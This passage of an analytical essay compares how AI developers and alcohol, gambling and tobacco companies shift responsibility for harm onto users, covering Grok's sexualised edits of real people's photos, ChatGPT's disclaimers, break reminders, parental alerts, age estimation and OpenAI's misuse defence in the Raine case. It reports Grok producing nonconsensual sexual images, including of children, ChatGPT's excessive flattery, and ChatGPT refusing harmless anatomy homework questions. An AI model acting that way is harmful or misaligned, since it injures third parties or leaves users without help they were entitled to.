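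Altman's plan combined more freedom for adults with safeguards. It depended on age checks, which are a system-level measure, and on the company's ability to recognise a crisis. Recognising a crisis is the difficult part, because an age check can show that a user is 40 but not that he has become delusional. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of messages without ever stopping a conversation. Altman also compared the policy to film ratings, but a film is the same for every viewer and can be rated before release, while ChatGPT writes its answers during the conversation and nobody has reviewed them beforehand. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, asked whether OpenAI could keep ChatGPT safe after the change, which is a better question than whether adults should be allowed to read erotica.

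### Grok and the sexual images

The argument over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about harm to people who had never chosen to use it. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. In late December users of X, which Musk also owns, began asking Grok to alter photographs that other people had posted. They would reply to a woman's picture asking Grok to put her in a bikini or take off her clothes, and Grok would often post the result publicly in the same thread. Some of the pictures showed children. Grok made these images even though xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

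Musk and X blamed users for illegal content made with Grok. In early January 2026 a supporter wrote on X that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for writing something bad. Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated the warning and said the company removed illegal material, suspended accounts and worked with law enforcement. Neither statement announced a change to Grok. Later that month Musk added that Grok made images only when users asked for them.

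All of this may be true, and people who ask for such images deserve blame, but a pen is a poor comparison for Grok. A pen maker cannot see what customers write, and a pen cannot be designed to reject a request. Grok produced these images on xAI's computers and posted them from its own account on X, so the companies could have stopped them at several points.

On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, although the separate Grok app still offered it to others. The British prime minister's office called this insulting to victims because it turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. Journalists still got sexualised images from the separate app after that.

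Regulators treated the companies as having duties of their own. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. California's attorney general announced one into xAI on 14 January, and the European Commission opened its own into X on 26 January. Musk accused the British government of wanting an excuse for censorship, adding an appeal to freedom to his earlier argument that users were to blame.

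Of the public statements discussed here, X's first response is the clearest case of deflection. The users could have prevented the harm and knew what they were doing, so it was fair to hold them responsible. But X could have prevented far more of it with far less effort, as it showed by introducing restrictions within about two weeks. Until then, it threatened users instead of changing the product. The restrictions count in X's favour, but they would have counted more if X had introduced them before governments protested.

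### Freedom for adults and blame for wrongdoers

The argument that adults should be free to choose is strongest when the person choosing bears most of the risk. A novelist who wants to write a violent scene, or a patient who wants blunt information about a disease, loses something when a chatbot refuses. Companies are also poor judges of what is good for hundreds of millions of strangers, and many people would not want them to try. These are good reasons to permit a use. But someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about painkillers has not chosen to receive the wrong dose, and the reasons for permitting the question do not show that the product is well made, that the user understands the risk, or who should pay when the product fails.

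Freedom of choice does not excuse harm to someone else. The women in the photographs had chosen only to post a picture. Companies therefore tend to blame bad actors when a product harms third parties, and to appeal to freedom of choice when it harms its user.

The claim that bad actors are to blame is also partly right. A fraudster or a stalker acts on purpose, and it would be strange to excuse him because a chatbot helped. The threat of punishment may deter some imitators. A determined wrongdoer is also hard for a company to spot if he breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking questions.

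That last point matters most when misuse is rare and well hidden. On X, a great many users made the same request, in public and in plain words. When misuse is that common and visible, the company should expect it and design for it. Purdue was in much the same position once it knew that people were abusing OxyContin.

### Energy use per query

Developers have also published figures for the energy that a single query uses. In June 2025 Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second. That August, Google put a typical text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. Such figures can look like another way of shifting responsibility for a system-level problem to individuals, as when the oil company BP encouraged people in the 2000s to calculate their own carbon footprints.

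The comparison with BP mostly fails. BP used its calculator to encourage people to see emissions as something for them to reduce, whereas the AI companies use their figures to tell users that they have little to worry about, without asking them to take on a duty. Critics and journalists had also been quoting figures per query, some of them much higher, so the companies were answering a question that people were already asking.

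A better objection is that a figure per query makes the total hard to see. A billion queries a day at Altman's figure would use 340 megawatt-hours, not counting the energy for training models. At the hearing where Altman spoke about freedom, the data centre company CoreWeave gave senators national figures instead. Its testimony, in *Senate Hearing 119-143*, cites a government report that data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. These figures overstate AI's share, since data centres do much besides AI. But CoreWeave used the total to ask for more power supplies and faster permits, and the total is also what matters for the grid and the climate. Users have no say in where a data centre gets its electricity. Figures per query can make AI's energy use seem smaller than it is, but they do not shift responsibility for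 it onto users.

### Statements that accept responsibility

Developers have sometimes blamed themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and wrote that it had fallen short. In August, on the day the Raine family sued, it acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That admission was useful to the public, but it was about the product in general, so it is consistent with OpenAI's later denial that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. xAI apologised in July 2025 after Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. It blamed a change to its own code, although Musk had earlier said that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts.

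AI companies differ in how much they say about their responsibilities when they are not responding to an incident. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek around the end of 2025. Google published broad principles for responsible AI, while OpenAI concentrated on safety. Both described specific safeguards. xAI's documents dealt mainly with large-scale harms and gave little detail about protecting individual users, and DeepSeek's did not discuss users' welfare directly. None of the four named a staff member, manager or board member accountable for responsible AI, so a general statement of responsibility is of limited use to an injured user who needs to know whom to contact.

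Aaronson and Moreno also put the same five questions to an older and a newer model from each company. The older models tended to give answers about the ethical duties of AI systems, while the newer ones assigned responsibility to people and organisations. GPT-5 answered that AI systems have no moral or legal responsibilities, but "the humans and organizations that design, deploy, and regulate AI do". Grok 4 divided duties between developers, deployers and users. These answers may reflect how the companies trained their models, but they are weak evidence of company policy because, as the researchers acknowledge, chatbots are unreliable sources about themselves. For example, the two OpenAI models gave contradictory answers about whether the company trains on conversations by default.

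Users who complain privately may get a very different response. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, including people who had received unsolicited sexual or violent messages. A few said that companies had blamed them when they reported problems. One said that the lead developer of a companion app would tell people who raised problems on its forum that they must have said something to set the AI off. Another said that a Replika moderator suggested they had probably tried to get around the app's restrictions. The researchers recruited through Reddit, treated the accounts as authoritative and did not check them with the companies, so the interviews cannot show how common such replies are. But they suggest that a study of press statements alone would miss some of the blame.

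### Whom users blame

If companies keep telling people that harm is the customer's responsibility, people might come to believe it, and Australian gamblers talk as if they do. For *Gamblers' perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm* (2022), Marko, Thomas and colleagues asked 363 people who gambled at least monthly what caused gambling harm and what could prevent it. The questions did not mention responsibility, but most respondents brought it up themselves. They wrote that gamblers should know when to stop, bet only what they could afford and seek help if they became addicted. Some blamed harm on greed or stupidity. A 67-year-old man wrote, "You cannot stop dumb people from doing dumb things." Only a few wanted the government to regulate gambling products and venues more strictly, and many thought the government's role was to provide information.

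Many of these answers closely match the slogans in "gamble responsibly" campaigns, and Marko and colleagues conclude that this is evidence of the messages' influence. The study cannot establish that influence, because it did not measure which messages people had seen and had no comparison group that had seen none. Australians may already have held these beliefs, and the companies and governments that ran the campaigns may have picked slogans that sounded like common sense. Most of the respondents probably gambled without serious harm, which would also make self-control look easy. Governments had been spreading much the same message, so even a proven effect could not be attributed to the companies alone.

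People who use chatbots seem more willing to blame the company. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants 11 conversations, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. When a chatbot pretended to be a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When a chatbot listed academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. More participants blamed the user when a chatbot was excessively flattering, but still only six, one of whom said that users "just blindly trust" the model.

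Blaming the model may help a company almost as much as blaming the user, because it shifts responsibility away from the company, which can pay damages and redesign the model, to something that can do neither. Warnings may also help the company. One participant said that a disclaimer "puts the company in a grey area", but this is a single remark and the idea would need testing.

These two studies differ too much to show that gambling companies have persuaded their customers and AI developers have not. Shi and colleagues asked directly about responsibility, using replies they had selected as examples of manipulation, while the gamblers answered open questions about harm in general. The chatbot participants were few and mostly young, and they were judging somebody else's conversation. Someone who had followed a chatbot's bad advice might blame themselves more, or the company more. To find out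 whether companies' messages change people's minds, researchers would have to show the messages to some people and not to others, then ask both groups about the same harm.

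## Warnings, responsible-use messages and parental controls

Alcohol and gambling companies have paid for large campaigns that ask customers to drink or gamble responsibly. AI developers show users messages, such as ChatGPT's reminder to check important information, and some give parents tools for supervising their children. These measures work only if somebody outside the company notices them and acts. Experiments on gambling messages give some idea of how often people do so.

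### "Drink responsibly"

Yoon and Lam (2013), in *The illusion of righteousness*, studied how three of the largest alcohol companies, Pernod Ricard, SABMiller and Anheuser-Busch InBev, presented their work on social responsibility. They analysed 281 documents, mostly from 2008 to 2012. The companies paid for responsible drinking campaigns and publicised what they spent. Anheuser-Busch InBev claimed to have spent more than $300 million and SABMiller $875 million.

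The messages that Yoon and Lam quote do not specify how much alcohol is too much. SABMiller's website called drinking "a matter of individual judgment and accountability" and described drinking sensibly as enjoying yourself and staying safe. This defines sensible drinking by its outcome, so someone on a fourth drink who feels fine can believe they are drinking sensibly until something goes wrong. It also relies on people judging their own limit after alcohol has begun to affect their judgement.

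Alcohol companies also assigned responsibility to parents. SABMiller and Anheuser-Busch InBev both ran programmes called *Family Talk About Drinking*, and Pernod Ricard's campaign stressed parents' influence on whether children drink. Yoon and Lam accept that this influence may be crucial, but worry that stressing it draws attention away from the companies' marketing.

All this supported the case against broad regulation, because if a minority of irresponsible drinkers cause the harm, there is little reason to make everyone drink less. The International Centre for Alcohol Policies, which spoke for the industry, said that "one-size-fits-all solutions are generally not effective". Anheuser-Busch InBev said its voluntary advertising code would "protect our business from future regulatory restrictions". Companies rarely state so openly that they are offering a voluntary measure in place of a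 rule, though this one concerned advertisements, not drinkers. Yoon and Lam studied what the companies wrote, so their evidence is about the campaigns' purpose and cannot show whether anyone drank less.

### The case for responsible gambling

Academic researchers have offered a more careful defence of responsible gambling. In 2004 Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer proposed what became known as the Reno model. *Responsible gambling among older adults* quotes their definition of responsible gambling as "policies and practices designed to reduce and prevent potential negative consequences". They thought that governments, companies and gamblers should all have duties, and that the gambler's was to make an informed choice. On this view, adults may decide whether to gamble if they have the information to decide well, and measures to protect the few who need it should interfere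 as little as possible with everyone else.

Prevalence estimates give this argument some support. *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players* cites estimates that 46 per cent of adults worldwide gambled in the past year and that 1.4 per cent gamble harmfully, so a strict limit on everyone would restrict more than 30 gamblers for each one who gambles harmfully. But the same study notes that many gamblers do not use or understand the tools that responsible gambling programmes offer.

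The model makes customers responsible for a lot. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* lists principles that other researchers drew from the literature and a survey of 107 experts. Responsible gamblers stay within what they can afford, keep gambling in balance with the rest of their lives, know the odds, stay in control, play for enjoyment and avoid harm. The principle of avoiding harm has the same flaw as SABMiller's advice, because gamblers cannot use it to decide whether to place the next bet. People with a gambling disorder also find it hard to stay in control. Even so, some of the Australian gamblers whom Marko and colleagues questioned wrote that people who gamble compulsively must take responsibility for stopping.

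Critics say the model suits the industry. *The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power* describes it as part of a system of accepted ideas that protects existing policy without anyone needing to plan it. According to *Much Ado About Nothing?*, many countries based non-binding strategies on the model, and critics now want to replace it with consumer protection and a duty of care for operators. The model's supporters still defend it.

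A slogan is a poor way to help people make an informed choice because it contains almost no information. A label on a gambling machine can be more informative. In one experiment, 66.5 per cent of gamblers understood a warning that stated the house edge, the share of bets that the game keeps on average, while 45.6 per cent understood the more usual wording, which gives the share that the game pays back.

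### What gamblers do when they see the messages

British gambling companies used the slogan "When the fun stops, stop" from 2014 to 2021 in shop windows, on websites and in television advertisements. *Impact of the "when the fun stops, stop" safer gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) reports three randomised online experiments that tested the slogan with British gamblers, two using bets on real football matches and one using online roulette.

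The roulette experiment had 1,500 participants and the second football experiment had 1,000, according to slides by Newall (2020). The researchers gave each person a £3 bonus to keep or gamble, and showed the slogan to only some of them. The slogan did not reduce gambling in any of the three experiments. The strongest effect in each was a tendency to gamble more, though such a trend is weak evidence that the slogan does harm. The experiments measured only what people did with a small sum while the message was on the screen, so they cannot rule out a slower effect over years of advertising.

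The companies' next slogan, "Take time to think", did no better. One of the researchers told Medical Xpress (2023) that people who saw it spent about as long on each bet and made about as many roulette spins as people who did not.

Messages seem to help when they tell gamblers about their own play. In *The impact of pop-up warning messages of losses on expenditure*, McGivern, Hussain and colleagues (2019) had 45 casual gamblers play a roulette game rigged so that everyone lost. Players bet less after a message about their own spending, while a general warning worked no better than a control message. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* describes laboratory experiments in which people were more likely to keep to a spending limit if a pop-up reminded them of it. These studies were small, and the roulette study used play money.

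The effect looks much smaller in real casinos. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* used data from 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 online gamblers. When the operator added facts about other players and common mistaken beliefs to a simple pop-up, the share of heavily involved gamblers who stopped at once rose from 0.67 to 1.39 per cent, so more than 98 per cent still carried on. The comparison was not a true experiment, because the two versions went to different players.

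Safer gambling messages also compete with the companies' own marketing. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* that people with betting accounts frequently get offers by email, text and phone notification, and must opt out to stop them. A gambler might therefore see advice to stop and an invitation to bet from the same company on the same evening.

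### Do individual-level measures get in the way?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein think measures like these are often worse than a waste of effort. They spent about two decades trying to help people save more, lose weight or escape problem gambling, mostly by influencing individual decisions. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, they write that some of their interventions failed and that the effects of others were "proverbial drops in the bucket". The paper responds to more than a dozen commentaries on an earlier article in which they argued that their field was on the wrong track.

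Chater and Loewenstein's explanation for the failures is partly political. They think that people often know roughly what would reduce a problem such as obesity, but that somebody profits from the problem and blocks the solution. Once the harms of tobacco were clear, for example, it was also fairly clear that taxes, bans and large information campaigns would reduce smoking, and tobacco companies fought these measures for decades. In their view, companies promote measures aimed at individuals, hoping that these will achieve little but will look to voters and politicians like a real alternative to regulation.

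Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known advocates of nudges (small changes in how choices are presented), called this a conspiracy theory. Chater and Loewenstein reply that it requires no conspiracy, since each company would choose the same tactic out of self-interest. That is a good answer, but the companies' motives are still an inference, and Chater and Loewenstein themselves write that companies are "presumably hoping" the measures will fail.

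Two other critics, Johnson and Dana, accept that regulation changes behaviour more than nudges do, but argue that this is a reason to be careful with it. They say a bad nudge wastes some money, but "poor regulation can lay waste to us all". They add that powerful companies often shape the rules to suit themselves. Chater and Loewenstein agree, and conclude that behavioural scientists should help to design better rules and build support for them.

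Several commentators also had moral concerns about using regulation to change habits that mostly affect the person who has them. Chater and Loewenstein respond that these choices are less free than they look when companies carefully design products, such as slot machines, to steer them. They want democratic debate, rather than experts, to settle how much protection people get. Bright, Parry and Thoma, in *The Influence of Private Interests on Research in Behavioural Public Policy*, add that policies should be judged by their effects on liberty and autonomy as well as welfare. But they think those values also count against the companies, because citizens lose control over their own laws when private interests can buy influence.

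The gambling experiments support Chater and Loewenstein's claim about small effects, at least for slogans. Their claim about weakened support for regulation is less certain, because their own account of smoking combines taxes and bans with information campaigns, so warnings and regulation can evidently coexist. Messages are probably more likely to weaken support for a rule when the company paying for them is also lobbying against it, as the alcohol companies were.

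### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

Critics said early on that AI disclaimers shifted blame to users. In *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models*, Berengueres and Sandell (2023) quote a user who compared Google's notice to a newspaper announcing on its front page that it might be wrong and was not responsible. The comparison is a little unfair, because editors can check an article before they print it, but nobody can check every chatbot answer before the user sees it. Developers need to give some warning to be honest, but it prevents harm only if users act on it, and those who ignore it remain exposed to the chatbot's errors.

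*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the best test of such a notice, a randomised experiment with 400 people. Participants answered difficult reasoning questions from an American law school admission test and estimated how many beans or sweets were in a jar. After each answer, they saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. One group also saw a standing disclaimer that encouraged them to verify the advice.

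The disclaimer made people better at telling good advice from bad on the reasoning questions, but not on the jar task. The experiment also tested two other measures, highlighting uncertain words and giving hints instead of answers, but neither improved people's judgement on either task. In general, the measures made people rely less on the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The disclaimer may well help less in ordinary use. Participants had already tried each question themselves and could earn a bonus for correct answers, so they had more reason to think about the advice than someone who wants a quick reply.

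*The Transparency Trap* (2026) concludes that disclaimers are ineffective even among educated people. Its evidence is weak because the 52 respondents, mostly young and technically skilled, rated their own trust, and the study did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

AI models' answers now rarely include a warning that the model is not qualified to give medical advice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models from five companies, three times each. This warning appeared in 26.3 per cent of answers from the one 2022 model they tested, and in 0.97 per cent of answers from models released in 2025. Across all the years, only 2.5 per cent of answers to questions about the safety of medicines included it, so the man in the earlier example who asked about painkillers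 would almost certainly not have seen it.

The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and they used the models through a programming interface, so they would not have seen a fixed notice in an app. They regard the decline in disclaimers as dangerous and want one in every medical answer. But they also found that models that were better at reading medical images gave fewer disclaimers, and if people mostly ignore disclaimers, a more accurate answer protects them better. OpenAI's terms still make users responsible for checking answers, which is hard to defend when the answers seldom remind them to do so.

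Developers can also make answers easier to check. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot provided sources. Explanations, by contrast, made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Users still have to judge answers that come with sources, but the company has done part of the work by telling them where to look.

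### Reminders that it is not a person, and to take a break

Some chatbots remind users that they are talking to software, and some laws now require this. The reminder works only if it leads users to keep more distance from the chatbot. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among intensive users. It recommends telling users explicitly that the chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care.

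Other researchers doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot would help, because most users of companion apps already know. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, 2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on AI companions, found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. In an opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that compulsory reminders could make isolated people more distressed, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They do think that well-timed reminders can be useful in some settings. None of this work compares users who got reminders with similar users who did not, so both the benefit and the harm remain uncertain.

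How a chatbot behaves may matter more than what it says about itself, because telling users it is a machine does little good if it then sounds like a friend. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and said the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The campaign group Common Sense Media tested it through its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, and published the results that October. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that when a tester confessed a crush on ChatGPT, it explained that it could not return the feeling, but then offered to keep chatting about school and life and added a blue heart.

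Break reminders leave it to users to stop when they may least want to, and users who dismiss one can continue the conversation. OpenAI promised such reminders for teenagers, but the testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into separate chats, which suggests that the system tracked the length of each chat rather than a teenager's total time on the app.

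The nearest evidence on whether reminders work comes from research on smartphone use. In *A Notification Based Nudge for Handling Excessive Smartphone Use* (2025), participants used their phones for about 41 and a half hours in an ordinary week. In a week when notifications told them how long they had spent on their apps, their use fell by 6 per cent, to about 39 hours. A week after the notifications stopped, it was above 42 hours. Reminders may therefore help while they keep appearing, but the ones in this study did not seem to change people's habits.

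### Age declarations and parental controls

In 2025, ChatGPT asked new users for their birthday but did not check it, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*. A child could therefore get better access by lying about their age. OpenAI requires parental permission for users under 18, but the sign-up process does not verify it, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute.

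Parental controls give parents responsibility for teenagers' safety. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes a system in which a parent and teenager connect their accounts, with either one sending the invitation and the other accepting it. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. A small team of trained people reviews the case before an alert is sent. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent is notified.

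If a parent and teenager never link their ChatGPT accounts, the parent gets no alerts and cannot set limits. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, say that parental controls on social media have not helped most families, because parents do not understand or adopt them. They add that the public does not know how many families have linked their ChatGPT accounts. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the controls protect many teenagers or few.

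Parental controls have also left gaps for families with linked accounts. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) tested conversations in seven risk areas from a child's account while monitoring the linked parent's inbox. They received some alerts about physical harm, pornography and health, but none about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware. OpenAI had promised alerts only for serious distress, so the missing alerts show that the system is narrow, not necessarily that it is faulty. ChatGPT also refused harmless questions, such as ones about anatomy homework, and the parent had no way of knowing. An AI model drafted the prompts and adults typed them in, so real children might have had different results.

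The October 2026 test focused on the dangers that the alerts are supposed to cover. Testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts, linked each to a parent and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In testing over several weeks, two accounts produced four alerts between them, one of which arrived three days after the first serious disclosure. The institute suspects that the system reacts more to an account's history than to how serious a single message is.

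OpenAI disputes this. It told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI said were necessary and others for longer, and it stands by its interpretation. The delay therefore explains some of the missing alerts, but apparently not all. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help pages only after the test, so parents who linked an account during a crisis before then would have had no reason to expect a delay.

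The emphasis on parents recalls *Family Talk About Drinking*. OpenAI also recommends that parents talk to their children about healthy use, and its critics agree. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told Fried that parents should have strong conversations with their teenagers about AI because "we just can't outsource taking care of our kids to a tech product". Asking parents to help is reasonable, and the alerts give them information they could not get by themselves. But if the system fails to send an alert, a parent who was relying on it may be less watchful than one who has no alerts.

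### Safeguards that work without the user

Other safeguards do not need a user or a parent to do anything. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, set protective limits by default, or estimate users' ages from their behavior. The Decoder reported that in 2025 OpenAI began sending emotional conversations to more restrictive models.

| Measure | Who must act | What happens if they do not |
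|---|---|---|
| Notice that answers may be wrong | The user, by checking | The mistake stands |
| Notice that the chatbot is not a person | The user, by keeping some distance | The attachment continues |
| Break reminder | The user, by stopping | The conversation continues |
| Stated age | The child, by telling the truth | The child may get the adult version |
| Parental controls | A parent and a teenager, by linking accounts | No alerts to parents and no limits set by them |
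| Default teen settings | The developer | Teenagers get the adult version |
| Age estimation | The developer | Children who lie about their age keep the adult version |
| Changed model behaviour | The developer | The model gives the harmful answer |

OpenAI has moved towards the lower rows of this table. In September 2025 it began turning on extra content protections for teenagers who linked their accounts to a parent's. It announced automatic age estimation in January 2026. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, gets the teenage version automatically. Teenagers cannot turn off the setting that reduces sensitive content. OpenAI now applies protections that it largely left to families a year earlier, which counts against a general charge that AI developers deflect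 responsibility.

Some of these safeguards worked well in the October test. ChatGPT refused every request that the institute classed as romantic or sexual roleplay, before and after the launch, whether or not a parent had linked an account. Clinicians judged much of its mental health advice sound. It told testers to involve a trusted adult in 94 per cent of the cases where psychiatrists had decided in advance that a teenager needed outside help, up from 87 per cent before the launch.

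Other results got worse. The share of those answers that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent, and for depression it fell from 63 to 3 per cent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the institute cannot attribute the decline to the teenage version. OpenAI told Fried that, according to its own larger data, users under 18 received more hotline information in that period. A safeguard inside the model requires no action from users, but a change by the company can weaken it for everyone at once without users noticing.

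In the test, age estimation failed to move any account to the teenage version of ChatGPT. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days in the manner of young teenagers, mentioning middle school, locker combinations and summer camps. Some said outright that they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies. OpenAI responded that it uses several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide, and applies some weaker protections in the meantime.

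The Youth AI Safety Institute may have reasons to be strict or lenient. It belongs to a campaign group, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute's funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates. However, the institute published its methods in some detail, and OpenAI mostly disputes what the results mean.

OpenAI has sometimes deliberately left the choice to users. Parents can set Study Hours, during which new chats start in a mode that guides students through their homework instead of doing it for them. A teenager can leave that mode by deleting one word from the message box. OpenAI told Fried that it had designed this flexibility after consulting education experts and teenagers. The flexibility is defensible for homework, since the harm from a skipped lesson is small and teenagers need to learn to manage their own work, but it would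 be much harder to justify for conversations about suicide.

### What automatic safeguards cost

Safeguards that work without any action by the user usually require the company to know more about that user. OpenAI estimates age using the topics people discuss and the times of day when they are active, so it has to analyse adults' behaviour to identify children. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) explains that adults whom the system wrongly places in the teenage version can leave it by verifying their age. The institute says that an outside identity company carries out the check. These adults must therefore either hand over proof of age or use a chatbot made for teenagers.

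Alerts can also harm teenagers. One character in the October test was a 14-year-old girl who wrote that her abusive father would hurt her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counts the lack of an alert as a failure, but alerting a violent father might have put a real girl in more danger. Connecting her with someone outside the home would have been safer. Teenagers might also stop asking for help if they know that a parent may hear about the conversation, although the test did not examine this.

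Age estimation involves a similar trade-off. A system that reacts to a single remark would restrict a teacher who pastes in a pupil's essay, but one that waits for more signals may leave a 13-year-old in the adult version for two weeks. Temporarily switching the user to the teenage version would be a sensible compromise, because a wrongly restricted adult briefly loses a few features, while a child left in the adult version may be at serious risk. OpenAI promised something close to this in September 2025, writing that if it was unsure of a user's age it would "take the safer route and apply teen settings proactively". A year later, by the company's own description, the accounts whose users said they were 13 were getting only the weaker protections.

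## The misuse defence in court

When someone sues over harm that occurred despite a product's warnings and safeguards, the company may plead that the user's misuse, not the product, caused the harm. American defendants can lose a defence by leaving it out of their formal answer to a suit, so their lawyers usually list every defence that might apply. A misuse plea is therefore weak evidence of how a company regards its customers. Its lawyers' later arguments to juries are better evidence, and there is a long record of such arguments from cigarette companies.

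### Putting the smoker on trial

In 1983 or 1984, lawyers at Shook, Hardy & Bacon ran mock trials to prepare the tobacco industry for upcoming lawsuits, notably one over a smoker named Rose Cipollone. They concluded that the smoker's chances improved when jurors thought about the safety of cigarettes or the companies' conduct, and the company's improved when jurors thought about the smoker's own choices and history. "The well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff," they wrote in a report quoted in Risi and Proctor's *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*. The mock jurors also rated Cipollone and her family as the worst witnesses for their own side and the best for the company, because her relatives could testify that they had warned her.

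Risi and Proctor examined whether company lawyers still argued this way a generation later. They collected 318 closing arguments from 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016. The trials grew out of a class action in which a jury had awarded Florida smokers $145 billion in 2000. The state's Supreme Court broke up the class in 2006, so each smoker had to sue separately. By 2019, about 250 of some 800,000 possible claims had come to court.

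The researchers used two measures to compare the two sides' language. The first is the share of a word's uses that came from the smokers' lawyers, adjusted for how much each side said. "Customer" scored 0.94, which means that the smokers' lawyers used it more than 15 times as often as the companies' lawyers. One lawyer's verbal habit can skew this score, so the second measure tests whether a difference holds across trials. It is the chance that a word appears more often in a randomly chosen closing argument for a smoker than in a randomly chosen one for a company. "They", which usually meant the cigarette companies, was only about twice as common on the smokers' side, but it scored 0.96 on the second measure because the difference was consistent across trials.

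The tobacco companies' lawyers talked about what "he" or "she" knew, the decisions the smoker made and the ability to quit. They said that smokers had "passed away", and they avoided "customer" and "profits", which would have reminded jurors that companies were selling the cigarettes. They also rarely used "free choice", saying it 32 times, compared with 450 times for the smokers' lawyers. The smokers' lawyers liked the phrase because the Tobacco Institute, an industry body, had conceded in a 1980 document that the industry could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. Company lawyers instead presented smoking as a choice by describing the smoker's life as a series of decisions.

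Company lawyers used smokers' relatives in their arguments, as the mock trials had suggested. One told jurors that a woman's sister, husband and friend had all known that smoking was dangerous, and that she had known it too. Another held a man responsible for continuing to smoke "in the face of begging and encouragement from his children". The companies also argued that smokers who had quit had never been addicted, and that those who had not quit had lacked motivation.

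Risi and Proctor did not test whether any of this language won cases. The Florida smokers also had to prove that addiction had caused their illness, so both sides probably talked about quitting more than they would have elsewhere. Proctor has testified for smokers as an expert witness, and in one of the closing arguments studied, a lawyer accuses him of trying to make the jury angry. However, his views do not affect the word counts, and the advice to put the plaintiff on trial comes from the industry's own lawyers. A jury has to decide whether cigarettes injured a particular person, so it must pay some attention to the smoker, but the lawyers were skilled at keeping jurors from thinking about much else.

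### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

OpenAI filed its answer in the Raine case on 25 November 2025. It argued that, "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", Adam Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, as *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He was relying on the family's allegation that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the model would stay in conversations about self-harm. If the family proves that, OpenAI will find it difficult to describe those conversations as misuse.

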